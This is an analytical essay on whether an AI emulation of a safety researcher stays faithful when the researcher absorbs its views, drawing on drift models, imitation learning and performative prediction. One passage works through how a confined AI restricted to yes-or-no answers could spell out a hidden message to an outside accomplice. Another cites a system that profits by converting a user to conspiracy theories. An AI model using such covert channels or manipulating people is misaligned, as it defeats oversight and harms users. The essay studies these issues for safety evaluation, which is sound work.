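A more recent trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, that share was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the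 AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did no better after the AI period than before it, so they had neither lost skill nor clearly learned anything lasting.

The trial has weaknesses. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary learning over those months could have masked a loss of skill. Some of the less experienced doctors also performed few procedures in the last phase. The experienced doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so they may have had little reason to rely on it.

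Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they did the unassisted procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on, a habit that might persist for a while when it is off. An original who reviews the emulation every week or two and does their own research in between is in much the same position as the Polish doctors.

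These detection rates are weak evidence of how much skill a researcher might lose, because spotting a polyp is a matter of attention and producing a research idea takes much more. The main risk is that if the emulation drafts the plans and proofs and the original only grades them, the original gets less practice at starting from a blank page. Any resulting loss of skill would make the original a weaker reference, since fidelity depends on what they would have produced. It would not be absorption, because the original would not have moved toward anything in the emulation's output.

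Suppose that before the project the original researcher could find four ways around a set of confinement measures, and the emulation finds three of them. If the researcher has stayed in practice, they list all four, and the comparison shows what the emulation missed. But if, after a year spent mostly on grading, the researcher finds only the same three, the two lists match, and an improved emulation that found all four would lose marks for the extra one.

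Asking the original researcher to rate the emulation's answer would not solve this, because they can notice that something is missing only if they think of it themselves. Their taste may be as good as ever. If somebody showed them the fourth way, they would see at once that it works and that it is the sort of thing they used to come up with, but the emulation's answer does not include it.

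## What happens over many rounds of review and retraining

Most of the experiments on wording, opinions and standards lasted a single session, but an emulation project would run for months. A small *drift model* shows how a slight influence in each review round can add up. Nobody has measured how fast a researcher moves toward their own emulation, so the rates below are invented and do not predict how a real project would go.

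### Two positions on one scale

Put the original and the emulation on one scale, such as how hopeful each is about a family of confinement schemes. The original starts at x = 0 and the emulation at e = 10. In each round, reading the emulation's answers moves the original a share a of the way toward the emulation. Retraining on the original's answers moves the emulation a share r of the way toward the original:

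new x = x + a × (e − x)

new e = e + r × (x − e)

Both lines use the positions at the start of the round. Subtracting the first from the second gives the measured gap:

new gap = (1 − a − r) × old gap

Suppose first that a = 0.1 and r = 0, so the original reviews the emulation but the engineers never retrain it. After five rounds, the gap is 10 × 0.9⁵, or 5.9. The emulation has not changed and is still 10 points from where the original began, but the original has moved 4.1 points toward it. A project manager would see this as a 41% improvement.

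Now let the engineers retrain, with r = 0.3. The gap falls to 0.78 after five rounds, with the original at 2.31 and the emulation at 3.08. If the rounds continue, both settle at 2.5. The general formula, with x₀ and e₀ as the starting positions, is:

resting point = (r × x₀ + a × e₀) / (a + r)

It holds because in each round the original moves by a times the gap and the emulation moves by r times the gap in the other direction, so r × x + a × e never changes. Here a is a quarter of a + r, so the original covers a quarter of the distance. The emulation ends up agreeing perfectly with the original but 2.5 points from the frozen baseline. Stronger retraining reduces the drift because the emulation becomes accurate sooner and has less time to influence the original. With r = 0.9, the two would settle at 1.

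In the earlier confinement example, ten rounds moved the original from 30% to 42% and the emulation from 50% to 48%, so a is about 0.097 and r is about 0.016. At those rates, both would settle at about 47%.

### A pull toward the base model

Retraining on the original's answers may not be the only thing that moves an emulation. Each switch to a newer language model brings in that model's habits, and engineers often penalise a model for straying too far from its starting point during fine-tuning. Both effects, like the lean toward the field's usual view, amount to a pull of strength b toward the base model's position m:

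new e = e + r × (x − e) + b × (m − e)

The original stops moving only when they agree with the emulation. Retraining then stops moving the emulation too, but the base model still moves it unless the original and the emulation are both at m. The only resting point is therefore x = e = m, however small b is.

The next table uses a = 0.1, r = 0.3, b = 0.05 and m = 10. The original began at 0, so the emulation's position is also its distance from the frozen baseline.

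| Round | Original | Emulation | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.40 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| 7 | 2.65 | 3.64 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 0.72 |
| 40 | 4.99 | 5.56 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 7.48 | 7.77 | 0.29 |

For the first seven rounds, the emulation gets closer to the researcher as they were at the start of the project. After that, it moves away from that starting point in every round, but the gap between the emulation and the current researcher keeps shrinking because the researcher is changing toward it. The researcher is halfway to the base model after about 40 rounds, and the remaining distance then halves about every 60 rounds. At one round a week, most of this drift would take years, during which the researcher would have many other reasons to change their mind.

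Without any influence on the original (a = 0), the emulation would have settled at 1.43, where the pull of retraining balances the pull of the base model. The gap would have stayed there however long the project ran, and the engineers would have known that something was wrong, but the original's drift removes that warning.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar loop in a whole population. Language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back, and then learn from the beliefs they have reinforced. The hypothesis is that this loop can eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs. A single researcher has some protection that a population lacks, because colleagues who have never read the emulation's output can still object.

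### An original who holds on to their starting view

In the drift model so far, nothing pulls the original back toward their earlier opinion, so the model is a two-party version of the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly replace their opinions with weighted averages of everyone's. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) explains that they reach consensus if the network of influence is connected.

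Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added stubbornness to this model. In the *Friedkin–Johnsen model*, people take in others' opinions but also give some weight to their own initial opinion at every step. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) writes that weight as θ, from 0 for somebody who isn't stubborn at all to 1 for somebody who never moves. For the original, the rule becomes:

new x = (1 − θ) × [x + a × (e − x)] + θ × x₀

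*Unique Nash equilibrium of a nonlinear model of opinion dynamics on networks* (2023) notes that stubbornness generally leads to disagreement or compromise instead of consensus. If θ = 0.1 and a = 0.1, and the emulation stays at 10 because nobody retrains it, the original drifts to 4.74 and stops. The gap stays at 5.26 because the pull of the emulation's answers then balances the pull of the starting view.

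With retraining at r = 0.3 and no pull toward the base model, the original reaches 1.63 after four rounds, then moves back toward 0. Both the original and the emulation end up at the starting view because it is the only fixed point left. Adding a pull of 0.05 toward the base model gives the system two fixed points, and the drift again stops part way, with the original at 1.14 and the emulation at 2.41. The measured gap is then 1.27, about half of the emulation's real distance from the frozen baseline.

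Even mild stubbornness can therefore limit the damage a great deal, provided that the original stays attached to their starting view. They may not, because an original who has published a more hopeful paper will probably defend that paper rather than the opinion they held two years earlier. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) describes a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model for a series of discussions, each starting from the final opinions of the last. In this version, a researcher who is stubborn within every discussion can still move nearly all the way to the emulation's view over several. If the unretrained emulation stays at 10 and each discussion runs until the original settles, the original ends the first discussion at 4.74, the second at 7.23 and the third at 8.54.

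*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) also models one person and one machine, in this case a user with a fixed prejudice and a recommendation system that adapts to the user's clicks. The system gets more clicks than random recommendations would, and it also shifts the user's opinion. Like a fidelity score, the click rate can rise partly because the system changes the person.

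A real original's a and θ would vary with how settled their view of a question is. Trust could also change these rates. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) mentions research in which inaccurate predictions make people trust a system less, which weakens its influence on them. An emulation that becomes more accurate might gain trust and so raise a.

### What imitation learning assumes about the expert

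In *imitation learning*, a program learns to act as an expert would. The field has long had a reason to ask the expert for help repeatedly. A program that learns only from the expert's own actions never sees the situations its own mistakes lead to. A small mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes more. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed the algorithm DAgger to deal with this. It goes through these steps:

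1. Train a first program on the expert's actions.
2. Let the program act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all earlier data, train a new program on the whole collection, and repeat from step 2.

This is close to a review round in which the original corrects the emulation's work. But DAgger assumes that one unchanging expert supplies all the answers, and its guarantee compares the program with that expert. If the expert changes, the collection mixes answers from different versions of the same person. Suppose an original answers a question about confinement with 30%, 33%, 36%, 39% and 42% over five rounds. The single answer with the smallest squared error across all five is 36%, which matches neither the original's first answer nor their latest.

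*On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor* (Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2019) considers supervisors who change during training and eventually settle, such as a person still learning the task, instead of assuming a fixed expert. Its guarantee compares the program with the best program for the supervisor's final answers, even though the program learns only from earlier answers. That target is sensible when the supervisor improves with practice. But if the emulation has changed the supervisor, the guarantee measures success against the changed supervisor.

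*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) allows the expert to change in much more general ways. Its imitator keeps a list of candidate models of the expert and weights them by how well they predict the expert's choices. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates assigns. Suppose there are only two leading candidates, and one gives actions A and B 50% each, while the other gives A 30% and B 70%. The imitator then chooses A with a probability of 30% and B with 50%, and leaves the choice to the expert the remaining 20% of the time. As the candidates come to agree, it leaves the choice to the expert less often.

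In a toy example, an imitator used about half a million candidate models to learn to choose restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients. Over 20 runs, it made an average of 487 requests for help in 32,768 time steps, in most of which no client needed a restaurant. No client quit in any run. Such a low rate of requests would appeal to a researcher with little time.

In this theory, the demonstrator's choices may depend on everything that has happened so far, including what the imitator did. The theory therefore still applies if the original researcher changes after reading the emulation's work, as long as one of the candidate models correctly describes how they change. This condition is hard to meet, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that in many practical settings no candidate will match the real demonstrator exactly.

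The basic guarantee is that, with high probability, the imitator's choices converge to the demonstrator's, given the history that actually took place. After a hundred rounds of review, that history includes all the emulation's answers, so the emulation converges to the choices of a researcher who has read them. The theorem is correct, but it does not prevent absorption.

Two further theorems compare actual events with what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. An event that would have been extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator, although the bound on its probability weakens over time. In an emulation project, such an event might be publishing a scheme with a particular fatal flaw. These theorems come closer to what a fidelity check needs because they use a history without the imitator as the reference.

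These theorems require what Cohen and colleagues call *fairness*, meaning that the demonstrator's choices may depend on what earlier actions were taken but not on who took them. The original would have to respond to an argument the same way whether they or the emulation had written it. Blind judging hides the source of other people's texts, but originals usually remember what they wrote themselves. They may also trust a source more once they know what it is, like the participants who gave more weight to answers they believed came from an AI. An emulation project probably could not satisfy fairness fully.

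### When retraining settles down

Another branch of theory studies predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study what happens when an institution keeps retraining its model on data influenced by the previous model. They call a model *performatively stable* if it best fits the data its own use produces, so retraining would return the same model.

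Retraining reaches a unique stable model if the data respond weakly enough. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model, γ measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the error can change. With squared error, the condition becomes ε < 1, so the data must move less than the model does. If ε exceeds the limit, retraining can fail to settle.

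Suppose the engineers leave the emulation alone until it has finished influencing the original, then retrain it to match the original exactly. An original without stubbornness eventually moves all the way to the emulation's position, so ε = 1 and the condition just fails. Every position at which the two agree is then stable, and nothing in the process moves them toward the right one. For the stubborn original with θ = 0.1 and a = 0.1, moving the emulation by one point eventually moves the original by only 0.47. Repeated retraining then takes the emulation from 10 to 4.74, 2.24 and 1.06, and on toward the original's starting view.

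Perdomo and colleagues also show that a stable model need not have the lowest error, even by its own measure. In a simplified version of their example, a coin lands heads 70% of the time when nobody makes a forecast. If someone forecasts a chance of heads above 50%, the actual chance rises by a fifth of the difference between the forecast and 50%.

| Forecast of heads | How often the coin then lands heads | Expected squared error |
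|---|---|---|
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 83% (lowest error) | 77% | 0.1833 |

The 75% forecast is exactly right about the coin it produces. The 83% forecast is too high, but it pushes the coin further from 50%, and the resulting gain in predictability more than offsets the error. By analogy, engineers who minimised the measured gap directly might produce an emulation that makes the original more predictable.

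For a fidelity check, the right answer is 70%, the chance without any forecast, and neither method gives it. All three figures are close when the influence is weak, but when it is strong, a good fit is poor evidence of anything else. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can pass very demanding calibration tests on the outcomes it helps to produce and still have the highest error of any predictor in the comparison. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends guarantees of stability to many more learning methods. The more easily a process becomes stable, the weaker its stability is as evidence that an emulation is faithful.

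The original theory also leaves out memory, because it assumes that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when the institution uses it. But an original's response in round ten depends on the nine rounds before it. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) adds this dependence. In one of its examples, the data move a fixed share of the way each round toward where they would eventually settle under the current model, just as the original does in the drift model.

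Retraining can fail to settle when each outcome depends on the previous outcome as well as the current prediction. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the model's next prediction copies the latest outcome, and each outcome equals 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the current prediction. With ε = 0.6, predictions starting from 1 keep growing, to 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and beyond. If the outcome depended only on the current prediction, they would settle at 2.5. The drift model can't produce this unlimited growth, because each party only moves part of the way toward another position. A real researcher and emulation might keep growing more hopeful if the researcher responded to a hopeful emulation by becoming more hopeful still, and the engineers then trained the emulation on that answer.

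Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about models that strongly influence the outcomes they predict. He splits each outcome into a part that doesn't depend on the deployed model, called the *stable signal*, and a part proportional to the model's prediction. Even a weak stable signal eventually determines the direction of what the model learns if the engineers use a suitable penalty or rescale the model after each round. For example, if clicks on a platform are 90% due to the order of display and 10% due to quality, the ranking eventually follows quality.

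An original's stubborn attachment to their starting view would be a stable signal of this kind. But retraining recovers only the ranking of the alternatives, not their absolute values. An emulation might learn which of five confinement schemes the original trusts most but misjudge how much they trust it. If the influence also varies by question, as it probably does for a researcher with both old and new opinions, Hardt's equations no longer guarantee even the ranking.

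Hardt also considers language models trained partly on text from earlier models. If a fixed share of each new training set comes from the real source and the rest from the current model, the model's distance from the source shrinks by a constant factor each round. If half the data is real, the distance halves each round. It shrinks much more slowly if the engineers keep all the old data in the pool. In that case, if half of every addition is real, the total number of rounds must roughly quadruple for the distance to halve again.

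For an emulation, only what the original researcher wrote before the first review round is certainly real in this sense, because later answers may carry some of the emulation's influence.

### What a shrinking gap leaves open

The measured gap depends on a and r only through their sum, so projects with very different rates can produce the same scores. In each of the three projects below, a + r = 0.4, the original starts at 0, and the emulation starts at 10. The measured gaps in all three are 10, 6, 3.6, 2.16, 1.30 and 0.78.

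| Who changes | a | r | Original after five rounds | Emulation after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the emulation | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.31 | 3.08 |
| Only the original | 0.4 | 0 | 9.22 | 10 |

The first emulation is excellent, and the third is as unfaithful to the baseline as it was on the first day. This is an *identification problem*, which means the data fit several explanations equally well and collecting more of the same data doesn't help. Even measuring a thousand gaps without error would not distinguish the three projects.

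Engineers can learn more by keeping every version of the emulation and asking each one the same question. If the emulation's answer has moved from 10 to 3.08 while its gap from the researcher's answer has fallen from 10 to 0.78, then the emulation accounts for 6.92 of the 9.22 points and the researcher for the other 2.30. This shows how far the researcher has moved but not why, since they might have moved just as far without reading the emulation's answers.

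Hardt proves that two consecutive updates are enough to calculate the strength of a model's influence, provided nothing else changes. With complete retraining in every round and no penalty, the strength is the latest change in the model's answer divided by the change before it. Suppose an emulation answers 4, then 2, then 1. The changes are −2 and −1, so the influence is 0.5. Under these assumptions, the original's own view was 0 throughout, and each time they gave an answer halfway between 0 and the emulation's answer.

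But Hardt also shows that the calculation fails when the stable signal or the strength of the influence changes over time. Suppose the emulation had no influence, and the original answered 2 and later 1 after reading two discouraging papers by other people. The emulation copied each answer in turn, so its answers were again 4, 2 and 1. Its latest answer would then match what the original had come to think independently, whereas in the first example it is still a full point from what the original would have said without the emulation.

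## When a changed researcher is still the right reference

Even if the organisers of an emulation project could show that reading the emulation's answers had changed the original researcher's mind, they would still have to decide whether the change was an error. Part of it may be ordinary learning, and a researcher who has learned something may be a better reference than the same researcher was at the start of the project.

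### Three versions of the researcher

Suppose the original believes that an AI system restricted to yes-or-no answers can't pass a plan to an accomplice outside. In the third review round, the emulation offers a counterexample. When a question is a close call, the system can give either answer without arousing suspicion, and the accomplice can read each answer as a 0 or a 1. Eight answers encode one letter, so 800 close calls can spell out a 100-letter message. The original checks the argument, finds no flaw and gives up the belief.

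A year later, someone asks the emulation whether restricting a system to yes-or-no answers keeps its plans from getting out, and the emulation says no. Whether that answer is faithful depends on which version of the researcher the emulation should match. The table's 30% is a made-up probability that the original researcher would have come across the flaw that year without the emulation's help.

| Version of the researcher | Their answer | Is the emulation's "no" faithful? |
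|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | Yes | No |
| Now | No | Yes |
| As they would have become without the emulation | No, with a probability of 30% | Probably not |

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare similar options for AI systems that serve people whose preferences change. They represent a person's preferences at each point in time as a reward function, which scores the system's actions, and ask which reward function the system should try to satisfy.

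If the system always follows the person's initial preferences, it can keep them from changing. A therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy thought patterns may go on encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. If the system instead satisfies the preferences people have at each moment, it can score higher by changing them. In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points for showing him one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system earns 100 points for each one it shows him after that. Over more than two steps, the system scores highest by converting him and keeping him converted. The system could instead use the preferences Bob would have had without it, but then it wouldn't help him improve more than he would have anyway. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options and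 find that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious.

A fidelity check only measures agreement, but it can still run into the problem with Bob once engineers retrain the emulation on the scores. An emulation that persuades the original can then score as well as one that imitates them.

We could avoid this by comparing the emulation with the researcher as they would have become without it, but nobody can observe that person. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) has the same problem with users of recommendation systems, so it instead estimates how their preferences would shift under random recommendations. It acknowledges that this standard will also penalise some harmless systems.

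An early copy of the emulation may not reliably predict how the original researcher would have developed without the review. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), when prompted to consider the other side of an issue, simulated people changed their attitudes less than the people they simulated, although slight differences in the wording of the prompts may explain this. If emulations are similarly rigid, the early copy would underestimate how much the original would have changed anyway, and organisers who relied on it would attribute too much of the change to the review.

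### The case for the present researcher

The argument for comparing the emulation with the researcher as they are now goes like this:

1. Researchers learn from colleagues and from rereading their own notes, and they are still the authority on their own views afterwards.
2. A valid argument is valid no matter who produced it.
3. So a researcher who changes their mind because of a valid argument has learned something, even if an emulation wrote the argument.
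4. A reference frozen before the first review round treats everything the researcher has learned since then as a departure from the right answer. It would mark the emulation down for rejecting the yes-or-no conjecture and give it full marks for defending it.

The fourth premise is hard to deny, and it matters to anyone who wants to use the emulation. People who consult a living researcher want that person's current opinions rather than those from two years ago.

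The first premise is true, but an emulation is only partly like a colleague. Nobody retrains a colleague on the original researcher's answers until the two agree, or treats their agreement as proof that the colleague can replace the researcher. An emulation also differs from old notes, because the researcher wrote the notes, while the emulation's answer may be the field's usual view in the researcher's voice.

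The second premise settles the case of the counterexample, which anybody can check. It helps less with opinions that depend on weighing many considerations, as most opinions about confinement do. Suppose there are five good reasons to expect a scheme to hold and five equally good reasons to expect it to fail. An emulation that raises all five reasons it might hold and only two reasons it might fail can make the original too optimistic without using any invalid arguments.

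### What a justified change costs the test

Even a fully justified change in the researcher weakens the check, because a check needs evidence that did not come from the thing being checked. Suppose a shopkeeper files down a one-kilogram weight until the shop's scale reads exactly one kilogram. Even if the weight was too heavy before and is now correct, the reading is no longer evidence that the scale is accurate. The shopkeeper would have kept filing until the scale gave that reading, whether or not it was accurate.

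The loss of evidence can be large. Suppose a faithful emulation would match an original who had not read its work on 90% of questions like the one about yes-or-no answers, and a poor emulation would match on 50%. Each match then favours faithfulness by 1.8 to 1. After reading a convincing argument for the emulation's answer, the original will nearly always agree with it, say 98% of the time if the emulation is faithful and 96% if it is poor. Each match then favours faithfulness by only about 1.02 to 1. If the questions are independent, ten matches favour faithfulness by about 357 to 1 when the original has not read the emulation's arguments, and by about 1.2 to 1 when the original has.

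The original researcher can still be right to drop the conjecture. The counterexample also counts in the emulation's favour, but more as evidence of competence than of resemblance to the original, because a faithful copy of someone who believed the conjecture would have been less likely to find it.

Which version of the researcher is best to use therefore depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to publish the emulation's memo under the original's name should ask what the original thinks now. Someone deciding whether to trust the emulation with 500 questions that nobody will review needs to know how often it matches an original who has not read its answers. Agreement reached by persuasion is little help in estimating that rate, and in the drift model the two could end up agreeing on views far from those the original started with.

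### Telling learning from mere exposure

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. To apply this to a researcher's opinions, organisers would need to tell the two kinds of change apart. They might ask whether the original researcher can state the reason for the change, would have accepted that reason from an unlabelled stranger, and still endorses the change after learning its source. The researcher would pass all three tests with the counterexample, but each test can give the wrong result.

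People can give reasons for opinions they never held. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues surveyed Swedish voters during an election campaign, asking about issues that divided the two main coalitions. They secretly altered some replies to put the voters in the opposite camp, then asked them to explain their views on those issues. The voters detected no more than 22% of the altered replies. *Depolarizing American voters*, which also gave people false feedback about their survey answers, suggests that people infer their reasons from the answers they believe they gave. An original whose estimate has risen from 30% to 38% might explain the new figure just as fluently, with a reason that had nothing to do with the change.

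Altered answers can also influence what people say later. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people later completed a memory questionnaire about their answers. When they had missed an alteration, their answer moved toward the false version 68% of the time. Only 19% of unaltered answers changed at all.

In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) used the same trick in Argentina but, unlike the Swedish team, found no change in voting intentions. People were also less confident in the altered replies, even when they had not noticed the alteration. It may therefore help to ask originals how sure they are as well as why they changed their minds. But these experiments swapped answers suddenly, and an opinion that shifts a little in each review round might not leave the same doubt.

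Asking for a reason can also lead organisers to dismiss real learning. After reading many failed proofs, a mathematician may rightly distrust a certain kind of step long before they can say what is wrong with it.

Asking whether the original would accept the claim from a stranger is meant to remove the influence of the emulation's authority. But if the organisers ask this after the review, the original already believes the claim and would accept it from anybody. Someone who has become more hopeful over ten rounds will find a stranger's hopeful memo sensible. The test can also be too strict, because people reasonably trust some sources more than others. If the emulation reports the result of a long calculation and its last fifty were correct, the original may be right to accept the result without redoing the work, even though they would not take a stranger's word for it.

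Telling the original where the change came from gives them a chance to reject it, but they have already changed by the time they decide. Once Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, he approves of having seen the conspiracy theories. Likewise, an original who no longer minds skipped steps in a proof will probably say that their old standard was pedantic. Other originals might reject a sound counterexample because they dislike losing an argument to a copy of themselves.

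Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter standard for AI influence than the changed person's approval alone. A system meets it only if the person would rate its results at least as highly as the results of its doing nothing, under every set of preferences they could come to have. For a researcher, this would mean that the researcher from before the review must approve too. Somebody who believes a conjecture would normally still want to see a valid counterexample to it, so dropping the conjecture passes. The rise from 30% to 38% probably fails, because the earlier researcher would want to know what caused it and the present one can't say. In some situations, however, only doing nothing meets the standard. Applied strictly to research, it would exclude many changes of mind that later turn out to be right.

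A colleague who has never read the emulation's work can check an argument such as the counterexample. If the colleague finds it sound, the organisers can reasonably count the change it caused in the original as learning. This check doesn't work for a gradual change in how much weight the original gives to familiar considerations, so it is safer to assume that exposure to the emulation's work caused the change until the organisers find another explanation.

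### People who expected to copy their clones

The closest evidence on how people respond to AI versions of themselves comes from interviews. For *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) showed 32 social media users eight ideas for clones that would act for a person, for example by replying to friends' posts or turning down invitations. Fourteen participants considered the ideas as clone owners. Six of these also supplied 100 of their messages, which the researchers used to prompt GPT-4 to imitate them. Three friends of each of these six owners then chatted with the clone for five minutes, and the owner read the conversations.

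Many participants thought their clone's conversations would show them how to improve their own behaviour. One felt that copying a clone somewhat challenged one's personality, but would call it "more like personal growth" if people picked only traits they already wanted to work on. Participants also expected some pressure to act like their clones to seem consistent to others. One wondered whether they would still be themselves or just imitating the clone.

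The paper's abstract says users tend to behave more like their clones, but the interviews recorded only what people expected to do. Most of the ideas existed only as descriptions and pictures, and nobody measured whether the six owners behaved differently after reading the conversations. The clones also varied in quality, and some seemed more enthusiastic or friendly than their owners.

An original who reviews their emulation in private has no audience to stay consistent for. They would have one if the organisers circulated the emulation's memos under the original's name, since colleagues would then expect the original to stand by the memos. Even in private, though, the original can still want to improve, and one who admires how clearly the emulation states its assumptions may decide to do the same. Adopting only traits they already wanted would be a sensible rule for a deliberate change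 like this, but it can't protect them from changes they don't notice.

Other studies have looked at AI selves designed to differ from the person. Potential users interviewed for *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) saw value in talking to aspirational versions of themselves. *Future You* (2025) describes an experiment in which 92 people met AI versions of their future selves in different formats, and *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) reports that such future selves influence decisions. That influence would be a success for a future self, which is supposed to give people a new perspective. A similar effect from an emulation would be a problem for the check, because an emulation is supposed to give the researcher's present perspective.

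### How much people differ from themselves

People also change their answers when no AI system has influenced them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024, since revised) simulated 1,052 American adults using two-hour interviews and survey answers. They compared the simulations' answers with the people's own answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. The same people answered the questions again about two weeks later.

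| Source of the second answer | Matches the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation based on demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation based on the interview and survey | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

People therefore gave a different answer to about one question in five. Park and colleagues consider two weeks too short for many of these attitudes to change, so most of the differences are probably inconsistency rather than changes of mind. When the researchers ran the best simulations twice for 200 of the participants, the simulations gave the same answer 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the people.

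Researchers sometimes divide a simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency. For the best simulations here, that ratio is 72.8 / 79.5, or about 92%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the 85% reported for earlier simulations of the same people was also this kind of ratio, not the share of answers that matched.

An emulation could reach a ratio of 100% without being perfect. Suppose an original, asked repeatedly about the same scheme, would say nine times out of ten that it holds. Two of their answers would match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An emulation that always said the scheme holds would match 90% of their answers, so it would agree with the original more often than the original's own answers agree with each other.

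Ordinary inconsistency can also look like absorption. Suppose an original answers 100 yes-or-no questions twice, while the emulation's answers stay the same. The first time, the original agrees with the emulation on 70 questions and disagrees on 30. The second time, the original changes 20 answers, purely because their answers vary around a stable opinion. On average, ten of these changes will create agreement and ten will remove it, so total agreement stays at 70. An analyst who looked only at the first 30 disagreements would see that ten had disappeared and might conclude that the original was moving toward the emulation.

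Counting changes in both directions avoids this mistake, but small shifts are still hard to detect. If 14 of the 20 new answers matched the emulation's and the other six no longer did, agreement would rise from 70 to 78. But if each change were equally likely to go either way, chance alone would produce at least 14 new matches about 6% of the time.

These figures come from members of the public answering general survey questions. A researcher is probably more consistent about a subject they have studied for years, but may be no more consistent on a new problem.

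## Keeping a baseline the emulation has not touched

After a year of review, nobody can find out what the original would have said before the review began unless the original wrote it down at the time. Most useful precautions therefore have to start before the first review round. General warnings did little for people who wrote with biased assistants, so these precautions control what the original reads and when, rather than relying on the original to resist the emulation's influence.

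### When a test helps to write its own answer key

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test. They compare its results with a *reference standard*, the best available way to establish who has the disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes two ways the test can distort that standard. In *diagnostic review bias*, the people who interpret the reference already know the test's result, and a positive result may make them search harder for disease. In *incorporation bias*, the test is part of the reference, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. This often happens when the reference is a doctor's judgment, because doctors tend to base that judgment partly on the test.

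*The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of a study that tests whether a hand X-ray can predict which broken fingers will need surgery, using whether the patient had surgery as the reference. The surgeons look at the X-ray before deciding, so it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict.

A review round can produce both biases. An original who reads the emulation's answer before forming their own is like a doctor who already knows the test result when reading the reference scan. If the original corrects the emulation's draft and the organisers file the corrected draft as the original's answer, the emulation's text becomes part of the reference.

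The problem is common even in medicine, where researchers have studied it for decades. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* examined 18 studies of a blood test for infection in newborns, and in 10 of them the comparison test was also part of the reference standard. *Dual-low spectral CT pulmonary angiography* compared two ways of scanning the arteries of the lungs, with expert readings of the same scans as its only reference. One method found blockages in 53.7% of patients and the other in 38.7%, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not measure the accuracy of either. An emulation project whose only reference is an exposed original has much the same problem. It may not even be able to compare two versions of the emulation fairly, because the original may have read far more of one than of the other.

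### Answering before the reveal

Sealed answers prevent both biases on a given question. Each one should include the researcher's reasons and a probability, and someone outside the project should date and store it.

Afterwards, the original researcher can read the emulation's answer and say whether it changes their mind. *The REFER (REFer for EchocaRdiogram) protocol*, a plan for a study of heart failure, uses this order. A panel of experts first decides whether a patient has heart failure without the information the study is testing. The panel then sees the clinical features from the rule under test and says whether these features influence its decision.

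Suppose the emulation matches 70 of the researcher's 100 sealed answers, and after reading its work the researcher adopts its answer on 15 of the other 30 questions. The two now agree on 85 questions, but the fidelity score is still 70. A list of the 15 changed answers is worth keeping, because colleagues can use it to check whether good arguments changed the researcher's mind.

*METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, the protocol for a study of two kinds of bowel scan, considers a similar staged procedure but rejects it because it would take too much time and staff for such a large study. It also notes that a panel that can't see the scans may get the diagnosis wrong. That problem largely disappears in a fidelity check, where the original's unaided answer is the standard even if it is mistaken.

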